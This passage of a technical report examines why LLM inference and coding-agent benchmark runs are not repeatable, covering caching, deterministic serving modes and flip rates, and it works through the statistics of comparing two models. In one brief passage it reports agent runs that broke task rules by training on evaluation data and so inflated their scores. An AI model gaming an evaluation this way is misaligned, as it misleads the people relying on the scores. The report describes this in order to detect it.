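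Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores for a prompt with and without a reused cache. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM in its default mode gave exactly the same scores in only 3 of 14 comparisons, and SGLang did so in 4. Most such differences are too small to change which token is chosen, but any of them could do so when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores.

So in a local test, the first trial of a question can differ from the second even if the server never handles two requests at once, because the second may reuse a cached copy of the question. The order of the questions can also matter, because they all begin with the same instructions and tool descriptions, which may be cached from an earlier question. A tester can avoid this by restarting the server before each trial or by turning off reuse, with `--disable-radix-cache` in SGLang or the `cache_prompt` option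 in llama.cpp. Turning off reuse makes agents much slower, since every step has to process the whole conversation again.

#### Work split between CPU and GPU

If a model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, llama.cpp and Ollama can run some of its layers on the CPU. The CPU uses different kernels, so moving a layer between the GPU and the CPU changes the rounding. A fixed split should be as repeatable as running the whole model on the GPU. But software that sets the split according to free memory may set a different one if another program has taken some of that memory. The command `ollama ps` shows the current split, which a team can record with each run.

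#### A different GPU, build or file

vLLM's settings for reproducible output guarantee the same results only on the same hardware and with the same version of vLLM. A new version may contain faster kernels that add numbers in a different order. Not every update changes the output, and in the Polish study it stayed identical after a change of graphics driver. Still, a team should finish its comparison of A and B before updating anything.

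Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often about four instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Two files with different quantisation contain different weights. They are therefore different models that need separate tests, and a difference between their answers isn't noise. Files with the same label can also differ if their makers used different tools or settings.

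Comparing checksums shows whether two runs used the same model file. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a program that starts llama.cpp only if the model file has the expected size and SHA-256 checksum. The program can check llama.cpp itself in the same way, and it records the settings for each run. Fisa tested these checks and measured the speed with one small model on a CPU, but did not test whether answers repeated exactly. Such records help a team work out why two runs differ, but they can't make a run repeatable.

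### Deterministic modes and their cost

vLLM and SGLang both have modes that are meant to give a request the same output whatever else the server is doing. They use batch-invariant kernels, which always divide a sum in the same way. In the example with four numbers, such a kernel would add in pairs for every batch size and always get 1010. For the KV cache, the kernel fixes the size of each part instead of the number of parts. It might divide 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232, and never into four of 250.

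SGLang has a deterministic mode, which the user turns on by starting the server with `--enable-deterministic-inference`. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published by LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reports tests on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials each. In normal mode, one test of prompts that began with the same text produced up to 18 different outputs. In deterministic mode, every test produced only one distinct output. The mode also works at temperatures above 0 if each request has a seed, because the random numbers no longer depend on the request's place in the batch.

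vLLM's mode requires the setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature for recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. The page lists the models on which the developers have tested it, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and both gpt-oss models. Qwen3-Coder-30B, the smallest model in SWE-QA, is not on the list, though unlisted models may also work.

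Estimates of how much deterministic mode slows inference vary widely. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% on a single GPU and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In Thinking Machines Lab's early version for vLLM, a batch of 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang and found that the mode cut total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. On servers with several GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the normal settings. Some of the highest figures come from overloaded servers with growing queues, so they are a poor guide to the slowdown on a workstation. On a single GPU, Xin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 39% to 49% for SGLang, close to the LMSYS figure.

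A team that sends one request at a time usually doesn't need such a mode, and batch-invariant kernels are slowest relative to normal ones when the batch is very small. The modes are more useful when a team wants to run many questions in parallel and still get repeatable answers.

### Where the deterministic modes fall short

A batch-invariant kernel doesn't guarantee that the whole system is batch-invariant. In December 2025, Yang, In and Zhang reported in *Batch-invariance* that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant with the first version of vLLM's batch-invariance feature. They hadn't tested the model for which the developers claimed success.

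Qin and colleagues tested much newer versions of vLLM and SGLang. They varied the batch, the size of the chunks in which the server reads a long prompt, the stage at which it computed a token's scores (prefill or decode), and the reuse of cached text. For each comparison, they checked whether all the raw scores for the next token were bit-for-bit identical. Each mode can use more than one set of attention kernels, and the table gives results for two, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and Triton.

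| Program and mode | Model | Batch | Prompt chunks | Prefill and decode | Cache reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama-3.1-8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3 or Triton) | Llama-3.1-8B | all | all | all | all |
| SGLang, deterministic (FA3) | Llama-3.1-8B | all | all | all | all |
| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | Llama-3.1-8B | all | all | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
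| vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | Gemma3-4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic (FA3) | Gemma3-4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

On Gemma3-4B, both modes failed in every category with both Triton and FA3. One cause was that the length of the longest text in the batch determined whether FA3 limited how far back the model could look, which also affected how FA3 divided the sums. The test is very strict, however, since scores can differ in their last bits and still give the same text. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug.

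Their own program, Vosti, fixes its choice of kernels in advance and comes with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and caching can't change the scores. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It runs on only one GPU, and the proofs hold only if the compiler and hardware behave as expected. The proofs also don't show that the answers are right, because a program could give the same wrong scores every time.

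Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, aims to make output repeatable without slow batch-invariant kernels. Most fast kernels give the same result for a request anywhere in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun therefore reads each prompt on its own, then fills the batch with dummy requests to keep its size constant during decode. It produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. Sending one request at a time to a local server also works, because the batch size stays the same.

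LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates text at full speed and then checks it by recomputing the tokens in groups of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this. LLM-42 works best on a server where only a few requests need repeatable output, but in a test of coding assistants they all do. Xin and colleagues found that when every request needs repeatable output, LLM-42 takes about four to five times as long as their own system, DETENT.

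DETENT keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which one the server uses. It finds the few values that choice depends on and fixes them in advance for the expected workload. Generating each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with the normal settings. However, someone has to tune DETENT for each workload, and changing the fixed values can change the answers.

### Repeating a run on another machine

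Repeatability means getting the same output again on the same machine, and reproducibility means getting it on a different one. None of these systems guarantees reproducibility. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude other hardware, kernel versions, number formats and ways of dividing a model between GPUs. Qin and colleagues fix the whole configuration, and Xin and colleagues promise matching outputs only within one installation.

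FP32 and LayerCast do more for reproducibility because smaller rounding errors change fewer tokens, whatever the order of addition, but they don't eliminate differences. A colleague who repeats the team's test on another GPU should expect a similar score and some different answers, even with the same model file and settings.

The team needs exact repetition on one machine to find a bug in the scaffold, but to recommend model A to another office, it needs a result that holds under small numerical changes. A perfectly repeatable run can't show this, because it would produce 27 passes every time even if several of them depended on near-ties that another machine would resolve differently.

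### Differences that start outside the model

An agent's context also contains the output of its tools, and even a deterministic model can answer differently if a single character of that output changes. For example, the search program ripgrep searches files in parallel and may list its matches in a different order each time unless the user asks for sorted results. Test programs print how long the tests took. Error messages include process numbers and temporary folder names, and some scaffolds put the date or time in the prompt.

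The team can remove some of this variation by sorting search results, fixing the date, giving every trial a fresh copy of the repository at the same path, and having the scaffold replace running times with fixed text. But if developers will use the assistant with ordinary tools, some of this variation is part of normal use, and a test that removes it may make the assistant look more stable than it is.

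Changed dependencies are harder to notice. If the agent installs the project's packages during each trial, a version released between trials could change an error message, a default value or the result of a test. The reference answer may then be wrong too. A container image with all the packages already installed, or a file that lists the exact version of every package, prevents this as long as the agent can't install others.

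Timeouts turn small differences in speed into different marks. If an agent usually needs nine and a half minutes and the limit is ten, another program running on the same machine may make it fail. A deterministic mode can also cause timeouts by slowing the model down. In Fisa's program, requests time out after 120 seconds, which a long answer from a large model on a CPU could easily exceed. The program keeps failed requests in its report but leaves them out of its speed averages. A team testing assistants should record timeouts separately from wrong answers and decide before the run whether they count as fails. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a model misunderstood the code or ran out of time.

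## How far scores move between identical runs

Rounding errors and changing tool output can make two identical runs differ. Researchers measure how far apart the scores end up by running the same system on the same tasks several times. Comparing a system with itself in this way is called an A/A test, and the flip rate is the share of tasks whose result changes between two identical runs.

### Ten runs of each coding agent

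In the largest of these experiments, Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened SWE-bench tasks. In each task, an agent edits code to solve a GitHub issue and succeeds if the edited code passes unit tests.

The researchers tested three open-weight models. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further as a coding agent, and Devstral-2 is a coding model with 123 billion parameters. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommend. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table shows the average success rate over the ten runs and, in brackets, the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

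| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Result at that temperature | Result at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
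| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. At temperature 0, for example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Someone who got the worst run, edited a prompt and then got the best run would have seen a 5.4-point improvement even if the edit did nothing.

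The standard deviation was no lower at temperature 0 in any row, and it was higher in four of the six. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so these differences aren't good evidence that greedy decoding makes scores noisier. But the standard deviations at temperature 0 were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and they would have been close to zero if greedy decoding had made the runs repeatable.

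Temperature affected DeepSWE-preview's success rate far more than variation between identical runs did. The rate was 11.0 points lower at temperature 0 in nano-agent and 15.2 points lower in R2E-Gym. The scaffold made an even bigger difference to Devstral-2, which solved nearly twice as many tasks in nano-agent as in R2E-Gym, a gap large enough to see from one run of each.

Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview ran locally on vLLM, while Devstral-2 ran on its developer's hosted service, so a vendor's servers can't account for all the variation. The 40,000 local attempts took about 3,500 GPU hours on eight-GPU machines, or about 39 seconds of machine time each. Since an attempt averaged about 31 tool calls, the local servers must have handled many attempts at once, and the batches would have kept changing. A team that sends one request at a time should see less variation, but the experiment doesn't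 show how much less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is specific to tasks, models and conditions like these.

### From one phrase to opposite outcomes

Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the first difference by only a few dozen tokens, and the difference still came within the first 1% of the run.

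One pair of runs shows how such a difference can change the result. The task was to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class, which splits a long list into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice in nano-agent at temperature 0. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

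The first run then guessed the file's path and searched only there. The guess was right, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the attempt failed. The second run searched the whole directory, examined the code's structure more carefully, put the method in the right place and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that the changed search phrase led, step by step, to the opposite outcome. The order of events fits this, but two runs aren't enough to prove it, because the agent made many more choices after its first search. A better test would restart the agent several times from each of the two searches and compare the success rates. If both rates were about 50%, the change of phrase would have made the two runs diverge without making success more or less likely.

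### Fifty-two runs of a single task

A score over 500 tasks averages out much of the luck in each one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured the luck in a single task. An agent receives a working program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it edits the program to improve the predictions. The score is the AUC, which is the chance that the trained model ranks a late flight above an on-time one, calculated on a million flights that the agent never saw. The original program scores 0.7148.

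One study combined three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. When runs that broke the task's rules are excluded, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107. A single run could therefore easily differ from its pairing's average by more than the gap between the best and worst pairings.

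The scores varied mostly because the agents had written programs of different quality. Scoring added very little variation. Retraining the same program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002, and the limited number of test flights added an uncertainty of about 0.0005.

With only a few runs of each pairing, the weaker one often comes out ahead. If the true averages differ by *Δ*, each pairing has a run-to-run standard deviation of *σ*, and the tester averages *k* runs of each, the chance of this is approximately

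$$P(\text{weaker pairing ahead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}\right)$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. The widest gap between two agents on the same model was 0.0053, for which the formula gives 28% with three runs of each. The narrowest was 0.0015, which gives 44%. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the same range, 28% to 44%, when they compared every possible set of three runs from one pairing with every set from the other.

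They also tested a larger model, GLM-5.3, with the same three agents. It beat GLM-5.3 Flash by 0.0091 on average, and with about 150 runs of each model, the difference was more than seven standard errors from zero. But when a single run of each was compared, the smaller model won 28% of the time. By the formula, three runs of each would reduce this to about 14%.

Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. These ten included the seven highest scores. Leaving them in would have raised the median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133. An unusually good result is therefore worth inspecting before counting it, since in a test with repository questions the agent might have found the reference answers.

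Both models ran on hosted services, where the software version, the load and the routing of requests could change at any time. The measured variation includes the effects of any such changes, which the experiment can't separate from the agents' own randomness. A local test would remove these effects. Slow drift probably contributed little, at least for GLM-5.3, because the first and second halves of its runs had the same average to four decimal places.

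Costs varied too. In a smaller experiment with three runs per pairing, Hermes did the same job on another model for $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices, so a single run is also unreliable for comparing costs.

### How many tasks change their result

In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Passos (2026) used a system closer to what a team might run itself, a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B on rented GPUs. When an agent's conversation grows too long, its scaffold cuts older material, and the agent loses its earlier findings. Passos tested whether automatically reminding the agent of its last finding would help it solve real repository tasks.

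On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. Passos then added 50 new tasks, and the agent solved 18 of them with the reminder and 23 without it, a loss of 10.0 points. Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it.

An A/A test showed that the first result meant little. Passos ran the agent without the reminder a second time on the first 48 tasks, and the result changed on 9 of them (19%). Six went from fail to pass and three from pass to fail, so the total rose from 25 to 28 with no change to the system. The reminder had appeared to help on five tasks that the agent first failed without it, but the agent solved all five in the second run without the reminder.

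Run-to-run noise may not fully explain the later reversal, since the 50 new tasks also ran on different hardware and the reminder may have helped less on them. With 48 tasks, the true flip rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 32%.

The flip rate is useful because it gives the size of the noise directly. If an agent has a chance *p* of passing a task, two runs give different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is also the variance of the difference between the two marks. For *N* tasks with a flip rate of *f*, the standard deviation of the difference between the totals of two identical runs is therefore

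$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{fN}$$

as long as the tasks vary independently. The nine flips that Passos found give a standard deviation of three tasks, or 6.3 percentage points. The rise from 25 to 28 was exactly that large, and the reminder's apparent gain was only one task more.

A broken test environment can hide this noise. Passos started with 129 tasks, but only 37 passed when he applied the reference fix, the correct solution that comes with each task. Installing missing test dependencies raised this to 68, and installing suitable versions of other packages raised it to 105. Before these repairs, no agent could have passed the other 92 tasks, so their results could not have flipped between runs. If 19% of the 37 working tasks had flipped, the flip rate over all 129 would have been only about 5%, and the agent would have looked much more consistent than it was.

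*AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a self-hosted GLM-5.1 on 32 test cases. The average quality score was 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet the agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The testers chose a model strong enough to complete many tasks but unreliable enough to expose variation, so this share of mixed results is probably high.

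The share of tasks with mixed results differs from the flip rate because it grows with the number of runs. With five runs per task, the flip rate is between 40% and 60% of that share. If an agent passes a task in one or four of the five runs, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs disagree, and if it passes in two or three, 6 disagree.

The same calculation works for Bjarnason and colleagues' data. They report pass@5, the chance of solving a task in at least one of five attempts, and pass^5, the chance of solving it in all five. The difference between the two is the share of tasks with mixed results. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%, a difference of 37.4 percentage points.

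| System | Tasks | Runs compared | Mixed results | Flip rate between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, temperature 0.2 | 500 | 5 | 27% | 11% to 16% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, temperature 1 | 500 | 5 | 37% | 15% to 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B, tested by Passos | 48 | 2 | 19% | 19% |
| GLM-5.1 in *AgentLens* | 32 | 5 | 50% | 20% to 30% |

In Bjarnason and colleagues' runs at temperature 0, scores had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points over 500 tasks. By the formula above, these imply flip rates of roughly 10% to 32%. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym shows the effect most clearly. At temperature 0, it solved 35.4% of the tasks in an average single attempt, and its pass@5 was 24.9 points higher, whereas the two scores would have been equal if greedy decoding had been repeatable.

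### Difficulty, scoring and length

Flips are most common on tasks that an agent solves about half the time, so very good and very bad agents can both be consistent. *SWE-NFI* (2026), a test of how well agents improve qualities of code other than its function, found standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.4 over five runs for several agents. The Mini-SWE scaffold with GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 in all five runs, so low noise on a question set may mean only that the questions are too hard.

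The scoring rule can increase the noise, because two runs with equally many mistakes can get very different scores. In *EvoWeb* (2026), by Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, agents build 32 web applications, each through ten successive requests. The main score, the Grade, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how soon a user would give up after a bad result, so an early failure lowers it more than a late one. If an agent gets half marks on one request and full marks on the other nine, its Grade is 0.50 when the poor result comes first and 0.95 when it comes last.

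Nukrai and colleagues ran seven commercial models three times each. The standard deviation of the Grade ranged from 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.043 for GPT 5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.608 and 0.607, with standard deviations of 0.023 and 0.028, so the gap between them is too small to rank them. The researchers also declined to rank the top two models, Fable 5 at 0.694 and Kimi K3 at 0.684, partly because they had run Kimi K3 only once. Three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the figures don't show that Fable 5 is ten times as consistent as Luna.

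Even very short answers can vary between runs. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* had models answer multiple-choice questions ten times each, in most experiments with a limit of three tokens per answer. A model counted as consistent on a question if it gave the same choice at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of the general-knowledge questions, its instruction-tuned version on 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B on 98%. Total accuracy hardly changed for any of these models, with standard deviations of 0.4 percentage points or less. Three tokens leave little room for outputs to diverge before the answer, so the small models must often have given two or more choices nearly equal probability.

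In an early study, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between identical runs. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. Across models and question sets, longer outputs tended to agree less between runs, in both their wording and the answers chosen.

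Longer answers were only correlated with more disagreement between runs, and harder questions may have produced both. The models ran on services that the researchers didn't control. When they ran the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic.

The effect of run length on agents' repeatability is still mostly inferred. Bjarnason and colleagues argue that longer runs amplify small differences, but they didn't compare success rates on short and long tasks. Their divergence figures suggest that the wording differs almost at once, with the median first difference at token 56. If the chance of a first difference were the same at every token, only about one in 500 pairs of answers would still be identical after 500 tokens. Beyond that length, more text can hardly make the wording less repeatable. A longer task could still make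 the result less repeatable by adding decisions that matter, such as which file to open, but it could also give the agent more chances to notice a mistake and recover, for instance by running the tests.

### From agent runs to repository questions

Most of these results come from agents that write or change code, whereas a developer's question usually calls for an explanation. Scores on questions may vary less, partly because an agent probably needs fewer steps to answer one. The agents that Choi and colleagues studied made more than ten tool calls per question, compared with an average of 31 per task in Bjarnason and colleagues' study. A mistake in one sentence of an explanation may also lose only part of the marks, whereas a method in the wrong place can break a whole program.

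Other differences could make scores on questions noisier. A judge adds its own variation, and an answer can fail a strict rubric because of one missing detail. When a question requires searching several files, an agent also faces many of the same early choices as in a bug fix.

The closest direct evidence is from RubberDuckBench, in which Mohammed and colleagues asked 20 models each of 15 repository questions three times at a temperature of 0.01. If only full marks count as a pass, Grok 4 passed one question in some trials and failed it in others, a flip rate of about 4%. This is much lower than the agents' rates, but full marks were so rare that few results could flip. Only Claude Opus 4 matched Grok 4 in getting full marks in every trial on two questions, and most models did so on none. With only 15 questions, the true share of questions with mixed results could be anywhere from about 1%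 to 30%. The paper reports each model's average over the three trials, which doesn't show how much its partial credit varied.

A direct test would have an agent answer the same questions about a repository several times on a local machine, at a low temperature and with one request at a time, and would measure the judge's noise separately. None of these studies did all of that. Until someone does, a team can use the agent results as a rough guide and measure its own flip rate. The table shows what different flip rates would mean for a set of 40 questions.

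| Flip rate | Questions that change between two runs | Standard deviation of the difference in totals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1.4 questions (3.5 points) |
| 10% | 4 | 2.0 questions (5.0 points) |
| 20% | 8 | 2.8 questions (7.1 points) |
| 30% | 12 | 3.5 questions (8.7 points) |

If models A and B have the same flip rate, the last column also gives the run-to-run noise in the difference between their scores. Model A's lead of four questions would be almost three standard deviations at a flip rate of 5%, but only 1.4 at 20%. To estimate the flip rate, the team can run both models through the 40 questions again and count the results that change. At a true rate of 20%, a second run of one model would typically change between five and eleven results, so counting the changes for both models gives a more reliable estimate.

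## When a difference between two models can be believed

Model A passed four more of the team's 40 questions than model B. The team might conclude that A is better on these 40 questions, or that A is better on similar questions, including those the team's developers will ask in future. The second conclusion needs stronger evidence, because a different 40 questions might have suited B.

*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises a statistical framework by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). The framework distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

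### Which noise matters for which claim

With *N* questions and *K* trials of each, the variance of a model's score has two parts:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{NK}$$

The between-question term is the question noise, and the within-question term is the run-to-run noise, including any from the judge. Both matter for a claim about similar questions in general, but only the run-to-run noise matters for a claim about these 40 questions, because anyone who repeated the test would use the same ones.

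Suppose one model always passes the same half of the questions and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance of passing each question. A single run of each would look much the same, even though all of the first model's variance is between questions and all of the second's is between repeated trials of the same question.

NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real data. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered the same question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question.

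In Miller's true-or-false examples, a lower temperature moved variance from within questions to between them. Wang measured both on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance was within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. A single run at low temperature is therefore stronger evidence about the questions in the set, but not about other questions. This may not hold for every assistant, because total variance didn't follow the usual pattern when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

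### The 40 questions step by step

The totals of 27 and 23 leave out how often the two models passed the same questions. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| A fails | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 40 |

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the true value it estimates. If a model passes a share *s* of *N* questions, the standard error is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*N*, which gives 7.4 percentage points for A and 7.8 for B. If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of 7.4² + 7.8², or 10.8 points.

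Because both models answered the same questions, the team can make a paired comparison instead. For each question, it subtracts B's mark from A's to get a difference *d<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 on nine questions, −1 on five and 0 on the other 26. The average difference is 4/40 = 0.10. Miller gives the paired standard error as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

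where $\bar d$ is the average difference. The nine questions that only A passed are each 0.9 above the average and contribute 9 × 0.81 = 7.29 to the sum. The five that only B passed are 1.1 below it and contribute 6.05. The other 26 are 0.1 below it and contribute 0.26. The total is 13.6. Dividing by 39 and then by 40 gives 0.0087, and the square root is 0.093, or 9.3 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from about −8 to +28 points. If the team repeated the procedure many times with new questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the results are compatible with no difference, with B being several points better, and with A being more than 20 points better.

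Pairing reduces the standard error when the same questions are hard for both models, because that shared difficulty cancels out. Here it helps only a little, because the models disagree on 14 of the 40 questions. Wang compared many pairs of models on many question sets and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. By that rule of thumb, the team's standard error would be 7.7 points, so a lead of 10 points would be only 1.3 standard errors even with a more typical pair of models.

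#### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is a simpler check for pass-or-fail marks. It leaves out the 26 questions on which the models got the same mark, because they don't show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 14 questions would be as likely to favour A as B, and the chance of at least nine favouring A would be 3,473/16,384, or 21%. A lead this large for B would be equally likely, so the test doubles the figure, which gives a p-value of 0.42.

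The p-value is the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For a significant result, A would have needed to win at least 12 of the 14 disagreements, a lead of at least ten questions rather than the four it had.

#### The claim about these 40 questions

For the narrower claim, the team needs to know how much its models' results vary between runs. If both models have a flip rate of 19%, the rate Passos found when he ran a local agent twice, run-to-run noise alone gives the difference in totals a standard deviation of √(0.19 × 40) = 2.8 questions, or 6.9 points. The 10-point lead is 1.45 standard deviations, which is still too small to rule out chance.

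| Claim | Noise that matters | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better on questions like these | Between and within questions | 9.3 points | −8 to +28 |
| A is better on these 40, with a 19% flip rate | Within questions | 6.9 points | −4 to +24 |
| A is better on these 40, with marks that never change | None | 0 | exactly +10 |

The last row is the case that testers assume when they ask each question once.

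The 9.3 points already include the run-to-run noise, because the marks came from a real run, so adding the 6.9 points would count that noise twice. Subtracting the variances (9.3² − 6.9²) and taking the square root leaves a standard error of about 6.3 points from the choice of questions. Even if the 10-point lead persisted through unlimited trials of these 40 questions, it would be only 1.6 standard errors, so the team couldn't be confident that it applied to other questions.

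To replace the assumed 19% with its own figure, the team has to repeat the run. It is better to calculate the variance of each question's marks across the runs and average these variances than to take the standard deviation of the totals, which Wang shows wastes information. In his example of five runs through 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a pass, the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions.

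### Questions that are not independent

The paired standard error assumes that each question provides separate evidence. Five questions about the same module don't, because one misunderstanding can spoil several answers. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller's formula for paired differences in clusters is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(d_{i,c} - \bar d)(d_{j,c} - \bar d)}$$

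where *c* runs over the clusters, and *i* and *j* over the questions in each. This amounts to adding up the deviations from the average within each cluster, squaring each cluster's total and summing the squares. If A's wins are in some modules and B's are in others, the deviations reinforce each other and the standard error grows.

Suppose the 40 questions cover eight modules, with five questions each. A leads by four questions in one module and three in another, ties with B in four modules, and trails by one question in the seventh and two in the eighth. A's average lead is 0.1 per question, or half a question per module, so the deviations from that average are 3.5, 2.5, −0.5 (four times), −1.5 and −2.5. Their squares add up to 28, so the standard error of the lead is √28/40, or 13.2 percentage points. The 40 questions then provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones.

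Clustering can matter even more for a single model's score. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Clustering often matters less for a paired difference, because a module's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both models.

Repeated trials also form clusters. If the team asks each question three times, it has 120 marks per model but still only 40 questions. It should average the three marks for each question and then calculate the standard error from the 40 averages.

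All 40 questions come from one repository. If the team wants to know which model is better for that repository, only clusters within it matter, because future questions will be about the same code. But if the team wants to choose a model for all the company's projects, all 40 questions form a single cluster.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses the published results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified to measure the effect of having few repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 of the 500 tasks and compared each system's score on them with its score on all 500. When the 40 tasks came from anywhere in the set, the standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the 500-task score 95% of the time. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the standard deviation rose to 9.0 points. With all 40 from a single repository, the intervals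 contained the 500-task score only 83% of the time.

A clustered error doesn't solve this problem. When Qiu resampled whole repositories, the intervals contained the full score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository can't show how much repositories differ. Qiu instead estimated the variation between repositories from ten other systems' results on the same tasks and widened the ordinary intervals to account for it, which raised that share to 94% or 95%. These experiments concern single scores, so they don't show how much the difference between two models would vary across repositories.

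### Very small question sets

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent marks is approximately normally distributed. The approximation can be poor for small question sets. If a model passes all ten questions in a set, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail.

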